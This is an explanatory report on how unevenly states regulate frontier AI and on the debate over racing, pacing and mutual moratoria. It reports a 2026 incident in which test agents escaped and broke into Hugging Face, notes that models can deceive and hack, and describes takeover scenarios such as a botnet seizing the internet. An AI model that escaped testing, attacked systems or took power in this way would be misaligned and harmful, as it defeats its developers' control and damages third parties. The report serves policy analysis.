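# Uneven AI regulation between states: its effects on power and risk, and how limits might be negotiated

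## How unevenly do states govern AI today?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules and agreements with companies, and they do so to very different degrees. The European Union (EU) imposes legal duties on the developers of the most capable models and can fine them. The United States has no general federal law of that kind, though some US states do. China registers and inspects AI services that reach the public, while the United Kingdom mostly relies on developers to cooperate. *Regulatory asymmetry* means a lasting difference between states in how far they bind AI developers or users, on paper or in enforcement. (The EU is a union of 27 states, but it makes most of its AI law in common, so comparisons usually treat it as one.)

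The most visible difference between states is that one imposes a legal duty and another does not. Enforcement can differ even where the statutes look alike, because one state has inspectors and the political will to use them and another has neither. A law may also cover less than its title suggests. The EU's AI Act applies to suppliers anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, but it excludes purely military systems, as EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, notes in its summary of the law. The exclusion covers systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security in practice. Two states could therefore have the same civilian law but very different limits on what their armed forces may build.

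### Which models, and which states

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing and programming to running other software as an "agent" that takes a series of steps by itself. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators often use *training compute* as a stand-in. This is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that number in about twelve days at full speed.

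The threshold is only a presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide to classify a model if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. This matters because compute is an imperfect guide. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. One such technique lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

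*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. For years the idea was mostly theoretical. In July 2026 an agent system built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts considered the incident both a loss of control and a cyberattack. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 agents took part while OpenAI was testing the models, and Anthropic, another American developer, reported similar events in its own tests. A company in one state can thus cause harm in another before it has released anything, which is one reason differences between national rules matter to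 other states.

Few states have frontier developers to regulate. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes the companies that build models, make chips and supply computing centres as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. It puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Europe has few frontier companies, and the best known is the French firm Mistral AI. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. So the EU, which has the broadest law on frontier models, mostly regulates laboratories outside its territory, and its leverage over them comes from the size of its market.

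The table compares four jurisdictions as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Binding duties on frontier developers | Power to inspect or block a model | Penalties | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Both, once the model falls under the Act | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Formal questions to developers since August 2026 |
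| United States | No general federal statute; California binds them, and New York will from January 2027 | No general federal power over frontier models | In California, up to $1 million per violation | Inquiries by several US states into the 2026 incidents |
| China | Duties on services for the public, with no compute threshold | Both, for services for the public | Orders to correct or suspend a service; fines under other laws | Routine assessment and registration of services |
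| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | None; officials test models by agreement | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |

### The European Union: wide powers, first questions

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also sets out heavier duties for developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". These developers must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told reporters in November 2026 that developers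 must have outside experts test very capable models and must keep monitoring them after release.

These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the European Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's guidance. Since then, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

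The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document, separate from the Act, that gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with it. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, whereas X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has given up one convenient way of proving that it does.

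The AI Office used its new powers within a month, though in their mildest form. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, and if an answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

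The Commission sent a second round of requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the developers had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Some newspapers had already called the inquiry an investigation in October, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that an investigation is possible afterwards.

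It is disputed whether the law covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, because the agents had escaped during tests, before any release. Some legal experts hold that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, read it more broadly, telling reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. One argument for this broader reading is that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models, a duty that would make little sense if the law began only at release. No court has confirmed this reading. Even if it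 is right, the EU would act only after an escape and would have no control over the test that led to it.

The other doubt concerns capacity. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people as enforcement began. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, a policy organisation, considered the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders in the autumn, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups asked for the EU to be able to check what developers declare about themselves, for example on compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations. They also want the Commission to go beyond asking questions where necessary,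 up to fines and removal from the market. The groups are campaigners with a position to defend, but Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press supports their point.

Outside frontier models, the EU has delayed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety parts of products like machinery. The duties were to begin in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for safety parts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The official reason, given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were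 late, which made compliance costlier than legislators had expected. Chatham House sees a wider retreat driven by industry pressure and fear of an American backlash, an explanation compatible with the official one.

The same package also tightened the law by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies even to suppliers that never intended such use, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards. Enforcement may also vary within the EU, because national authorities supervise many AI systems and the Commission acknowledges that results depend on member states appointing and properly funding those authorities.

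### The United States: federal promises, US-state laws

American law on AI comes mostly from the states. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* points out that the states control contract, property, corporate and tort law, which govern much of what AI companies may do, and that they also lead in writing rules on AI itself. The federal government has relied more on executive orders, which a new president can cancel. President Biden's order of October 2023 addressed national security risks, among other things, but imposed few binding limits on model development. In January 2025 President Trump replaced that approach with an order that makes American leadership in AI an explicit priority.

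The main federal instrument on advanced AI is now voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Superintelligence" normally means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields, but since that month the US government has also used the word for AI in general.) NDTV Profit reported that the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, and companies that break it face no statutory fine.

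California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large frontier developers to write safety protocols and report incidents. Illinois's binding AI rules include a ban, in force since January 2026, on discriminatory uses of AI in employment.

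These statutes matter more than one might expect of US state laws, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. But the Californian law mainly requires disclosure. It doesn't let any official have a dangerous model withdrawn, as the AI Office can, and for a company with billions in revenue its maximum fine is tiny compared with 3 percent of turnover.

The combination may not last. Chatham House notes that Trump has tried to stop individual US states from regulating AI, and if he succeeded, mostly voluntary promises would remain. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The new Congress could strengthen regulation, but it would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

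### China: close control of services

China regulates AI too. It introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, followed by rules on "deep synthesis" (artificial images, audio and video) and on generative AI. According to Wu, the rules are meant to strengthen the Communist Party's control over information, make the country technologically self-sufficient and keep AI content in line with "socialist core values".

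Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can also order it to correct faults, and can suspend the service if it refuses. Further rules, on AI services that imitate human interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before that date, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents, so the rules quickly changed what large companies offer.

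The Interim Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a powerful model used only inside a laboratory. They also contain no compute threshold and no special duty to test a model for loss of control before using it internally. The maker of a public chatbot, however, can face immediate trouble if the chatbot gives a forbidden answer about politics.

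Which country is stricter therefore depends on the activity, so sorting states into "governed" and "ungoverned" is misleading. China controls content and AI services offered to the public more closely than any US law does. US federal policy is permissive, but California, where the leading US laboratories are based, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which the Chinese measures do not. Rules on content do little about risks that cross borders, such as an agent that escapes during a test. For those risks, the rules that matter are those on development, testing and incident reporting. The EU has the most demanding rules of this kind, but the smallest AI industry of the three.

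Wu argues that in both the United States and China, the technology industry increasingly acts as a co-regulator alongside central and local authorities. He takes this as a sign that the two systems are partly converging on a patchwork. His article came before the laws and the accord of 2026, but the accord, in which companies promise to set up their own controls, fits his description fairly well.

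### The United Kingdom and other regions

Britain has an AI safety institute but no AI safety law. The government announced the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023 with £100 million over two years. The institute tests frontier models, but it depends on agreements with their developers and cannot compel them to hand anything over. The present government promised regulation when it came to power but then, according to Chatham House, turned towards attracting American investment. The government's AI update of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. Data protection, consumer and equality law still apply to companies that use AI in Britain, but no statute requires frontier developers to assess or report extreme risks, and none lets the government stop a release because of such risks.

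South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to identify and reduce risks, but its penalties are light. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. The government can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, and it relies on companies to follow that guidance. A map showing only which countries have an AI law would not distinguish either country from the EU.

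India has no general AI statute. Its government published guidelines in November 2025 that rely mainly on existing law and voluntary measures. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data. Chatham House finds the same priority in many developing countries, which lack frontier developers and depend on American or Chinese technology. In such countries, a law on frontier developers would apply to almost no domestic companies and might deter the foreign companies whose models and computing centres the government hopes to attract.

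## Should a state hold back its AI developers if its rivals do not?

*Restraint* means any choice by a state to slow, set conditions on or forbid some AI development or use that it could otherwise pursue. Requiring developers to test a model before release is a mild form, and banning a whole type of model is a severe one. Restraint is *unilateral* if the state keeps to it whatever its rivals do, and *reciprocal* if it lasts only while they do the same.

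The question matters most to the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers work. American officials and companies have argued against restraint in public. Chinese policymakers deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their reasoning from speeches and changes to draft rules (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, cites Chinese regulators' 2023 decision to drop a plan to license generative AI services in advance while keeping their strict rules on content. He takes this as a sign that Beijing, too, loosens rules that might slow its companies.

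### The case against restraint

Politicians rarely set out the whole argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Rules slow down the developers that have to follow them.
2. A lead in advanced AI brings lasting economic and military power.
3. Rivals will not hold back, even if the state itself does.
4. The winner can set safer rules later.

If all four are true, a state that restrains its developers loses power to a rival and becomes no safer, because the rival builds the dangerous systems anyway.

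The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It tells federal agencies to remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and it predicts that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. Vice President J.D. Vance made a similar case at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he told European governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also spoke of authoritarian states that use AI to "strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities" (quoted in Abiri). Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

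Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of the second premise in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the passage as the essence of the view it opposes, and mentions that the essay has reportedly been influential in US policy circles. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similarly strong claim, saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

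President Trump, who had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, softened at least his tone in an interview that CBS aired on 8 November 2026. *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, in The Indian Express, reports that he said "I don't mind guardrails" but objected to rules that would put the US in "a deep second position" behind China. Because he objects to falling behind, he could in principle accept any rule that slows American developers only slightly, though he did not indicate which rules those might be.

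Trump also told CBS that China "has no guardrails" (The Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). This misdescribes Chinese law, under which officials assess and register public AI services and can suspend them. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump's interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. A more defensible claim would have been that China has no special rules on what a laboratory builds for its own use.

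### Delayed benefits and protected incumbents

Two further arguments against restraint don't depend on China. One is that delay means more deaths and less wealth. If advanced AI can cure diseases and speed up economic growth, people who would have benefited during the delay lose out for good. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports slowing down but takes this argument seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

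The usual reply is that a delay postpones the benefits, whereas a catastrophe could end them. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for the next hundred years. A one-year delay would lose 1 percent of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by about one percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that an extra year would do nothing to reduce it, should reject the delay. So should someone who gives much more weight to people alive now than to later generations, unless the danger is also near.

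The other argument is that safety rules protect big companies from new competitors. Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge against Amodei's proposals, arguing that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. It also questions how independent the outside evaluators in his plan would be, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

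The charge is stronger against some rules than others. California, for example, requires only large developers to publish a safety framework, so start-ups are exempt. The charge is more serious against agreements among leading companies to limit how fast they improve their models. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's plan would need an exemption from competition law for this reason. Governments could set the limits instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. The American Conservative quotes Amodei himself as saying that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective method.

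Companies that argue against rules have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have cited competition with China to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Abiri describes how OpenAI, in its comments on the Action Plan, asked for relief from US state bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. These interests are a reason to check the claims of both sides, but they don't show that either is wrong.

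### Domestic rules that pay without reciprocity

A state may gain from restricting its own developers even if no other state does the same, because AI accidents often begin in the developer's own computer systems and many of its customers live in the same country. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, harmed another American company. Stricter testing rules would have protected Americans first, whatever China did. But this is only one incident, and an escaped agent could just as easily attack a computer abroad.

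A second reason is misuse. Abiri argues that AI has made deception and hacking much easier, while checking what is true takes as much effort as before. In May 2023, for instance, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered US share prices. He surveys remedies including labels that record where a picture came from, disclosure of how online platforms promote content, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. These all rely on domestic law, so a government that removes such rules to help its developers also removes its own public's protection.

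A state's rules on its own developers do not stop a foreign attacker from using a foreign model, but some rules apply at a later point. An American platform has to obey American labelling rules whether a fake image comes from California or Shenzhen. Similarly, a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences without knowing which chatbot the customer used. Unilateral rules are most useful where the harm has to pass through something the state controls, such as a laboratory, a platform or a supplier. They are weakest against someone who downloads a powerful foreign model and runs it abroad.

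Abiri adds that unregulated developers may inadvertently arm their country's rivals. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and intruders stole internal details of OpenAI's technology the same year. If dangerous capabilities spread this easily, safeguards at home also help keep them from adversaries. But models from less careful countries will spread too, so a state that regulates alone will still be exposed to those.

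### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri attacks the security argument for deregulation itself. The argument concludes that states should cut or postpone safety rules to outrun their rivals, accept some danger in the meantime, and use their lead to impose rules later. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He identifies three assumptions behind it and says all of them must hold.

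- *Durable lead:* extra speed now can become a lasting technological gap.
- *Drag:* safety rules cost developers enough time or money to matter in the race. (Abiri confusingly calls this the "low drag" assumption.)
- *Net security benefit:* being first makes a state safer by more than hasty development makes it less safe.

As evidence against a durable American lead, he cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 9.26 percent in January 2024 and 1.70 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. These figures are old by the field's standards, and some observers see the position in 2026 differently. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes frontier progress as dominated by two American companies, with China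 far behind.

Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows developers is mixed. In a pilot of a risk-management framework by the US standards agency NIST, 67 percent of participating companies said that it had streamlined their internal reviews. But companies use that framework voluntarily, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of binding law. Abiri also reports that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. The case supports his point that China does regulate AI, but it also shows that a rule can slow a developer considerably.

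Abiri argues that a race reduces net security at every stage. In the near term it spreads tools for deception and cyberattack, later it puts help with biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually it pushes states to deploy systems they cannot control.

Suppose, however, that he is right about only one of the three assumptions. Whether that defeats the case for deregulation depends in practice on which assumption fails, although any single failure should be enough if all three are necessary.

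The case for deregulation can survive if its only flaw is that a lead in AI would not last. Abiri concedes that even one year of superiority could justify deregulation if it brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence or the chance to set dominant standards. A government that believes this may treat short leads as a reason to hurry. But if leads are short, a state that falls behind can soon catch up, so second place is less frightening than Trump suggests.

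If the drag assumption alone fails, a government gains no speed by scrapping a rule, because the rule was not slowing development. This is Abiri's strongest objection, but it does not support a speed limit or a moratorium, which are meant to slow development.

If racing brings no net security benefit, it is a bad choice even for a state that wins and stays ahead. But whether it brings a benefit depends on what it is compared with. Abiri mostly compares hasty development with careful development by the same country. Defenders of racing compare it with a world in which China wins, and if that world were more dangerous, a hasty race could be the better option. To answer them, Abiri would have to show that safety rules reduce the danger at home by more than they increase the danger from a rival's lead. This is plausible for inexpensive testing and disclosure rules, but his essay gives much less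 support for a long unilateral halt.

### Pacing while keeping a lead

*Pacing* means slowing development without stopping it. Employees of AI companies called for it in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in his essay that September. He had argued the opposite before Congress in 2023, saying that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

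Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors faster, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, which he fears could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no probability for this.

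His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like employees have, to check whether the companies follow their own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

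Amodei also says he rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now, so researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His judgement is informed by running a frontier laboratory, but no one has yet shown how much a year of research would improve safety.

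Amodei's plan would not require the United States to give up its lead. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to prevent the theft of American models and their unauthorised *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposes four levels of coordination with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a full pause appears to be a distant possibility at best. The November essay proposes legislation instead, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

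Critics who want to race see the plan as help for Beijing, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei answers that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Whether he is right depends partly on the size of the lead and how fast each side works. If a leader twelve months ahead works at half speed while its rival continues as before, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival draws level after two years. If chip controls cut the rival to three-quarters of its former speed, drawing level takes four years. These numbers are invented, but they show why the plan includes chip controls, and why the leader can't slow down indefinitely and stay ahead unless the rival eventually agrees to slow down too.

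This is the plan's weakest point. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible only if the controls slow China by more than pacing slows the United States. In the example, the controls would have to cut the rival's speed by more than half. The measures that protect the lead may also make China less willing to agree to limits, and the plan eventually needs its agreement. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei could reply that a rival that cannot win has more reason to negotiate, but such a rival also has more reason to suspect that an agreement would make its inferiority permanent.

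Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much the lead is worth. He finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", since Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

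Other critics think that pacing is too weak. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race as well. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but maintains that the example is worth it because rival companies copy Anthropic's safety practices when they see those practices attracting recruits. Nobody can observe what the industry would look like without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its point.

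### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic had already faced a version of this dilemma. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, used to include a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

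There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. If a careful developer stops and its competitors don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make the world more dangerous. But under this condition the promise lapses when a race is close, which is when developers have the strongest incentive to cut corners. If every company made the same promise, it would bind at most the leading company, and none of them in a close race.

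A promise that depends on one's lead is therefore different from reciprocal restraint, in which a competitor can keep the other side to its word by holding back as well. To keep Anthropic to its conditional promise, a competitor that is close behind would have to fall further back, which no competitor will do on purpose. The same problem arises when a state slows down only while it is comfortably ahead of its rivals.

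A government can impose the same pause on all its AI companies, so that none falls behind the others by complying. No authority can impose a pause on both the United States and China, so they would have to make and enforce an agreement themselves.

### A mutual moratorium

A *moratorium* is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined kind of AI development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a moratorium on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement does not specify who would impose the moratorium, or what a state should do if another refuses to adopt it. It is best read as a demand for a common rule, since a moratorium in one country would leave other countries free to develop superintelligence.

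Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more fully that states are better off cooperating than racing. They define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can pursue complex goals by itself and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They say a state "races" if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others. They begin by conceding to supporters of racing that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that some other state is racing or likely to race.

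Even then, they argue, a race is dangerous for the winner. They list five kinds of catastrophe, by which they mean an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize control.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions leads to the collapse of society.
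- People gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any single system rebelling.

Technical research on making AI follow human intentions, known as *alignment*, would directly address only the danger of humans losing power to AI with the wrong goals. Addressing the other dangers also requires laws, diplomacy and public debate, which take time.

Supporters of racing answer that alignment research needs powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster development leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that find a model dangerous are also of little use if the developer feels unable to stop.

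They then question how much the winner gains. Perhaps no single advance in AI would let a state dominate its rivals, and it would have to be many steps ahead of them. Such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. If AI starts to improve itself so fast that one country pulls far ahead, that country's government is also more likely to lose control of the AI.

The paper illustrates its reasoning with a game between two states. The table gives one state's payoffs at each stage of the argument. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, but only their order matters.

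| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

At first, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. In the last row, a state does best to hold back if its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to cooperate too.

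The final change matters most. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the gains from cooperation make restraint the better choice, so the argument depends on cooperation being possible. Even in the last row, a state whose rival is sure to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The payoffs therefore support restraint only if both states hold back.

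Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this and take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state's own conduct affects what its rivals do. A state that races convinces its rivals that they must race too, while holding back keeps open the possibility of an agreement with checks and penalties, and perhaps of deterrence through threats to disable a dangerous project. They point out that rivals managed to cooperate during the Cold War.

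They also believed in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. Statements like Bessent's have since made it harder for Beijing to believe Washington is not racing. But statements are weaker evidence than budgets or secret programmes, and Trump's remark about guardrails at least suggests his position can change.

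The case for restraint would be considerably stronger if human extinction were much worse than domination by a rival, which the paper mentions might be true. In that case, "both race" could rank below "holds back alone", and a state should refuse to race even if its rival raced. But this follows only if refusing makes extinction much less likely. If the rival's project alone would be nearly as dangerous as two competing projects, holding back changes little.

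### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh the present generation against later ones, or how bad it would be to live under a rival's domination. But much of it arises because the sides make different guesses about the facts.

Trump and Amodei disagree about how likely loss of control is, and whether more time would make it less likely. Lautier reports that Trump told CBS that the danger is less real than people say and that the government can manage it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face show that agents can escape and do harm, but they don't show how quickly the risk grows with capability, or how fast safety research reduces it.

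There is also disagreement about how much a lead is worth. The case for racing depends on a lead that either lasts for years or brings a decisive advantage within months. Bauschard and Abiri doubt that a lead would do either. If they are right, a state that slows down a little risks some money and prestige but probably not its independence.

The effect of American restraint also depends on how China would respond. Restraint could help end the race if China is racing mainly because it fears American domination, but if China would race anyway, restraint can only reduce the dangers that begin in America. Transformer suggests that the American story of a race may misrepresent Beijing's aims for AI. Outsiders cannot settle this by reading official speeches because Chinese decisions are so opaque.

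Even two states willing to slow down would need a way to check on each other. During the Cold War, states could count each other's missiles by satellite, but The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. A state has less reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down when cheating is harder to detect.

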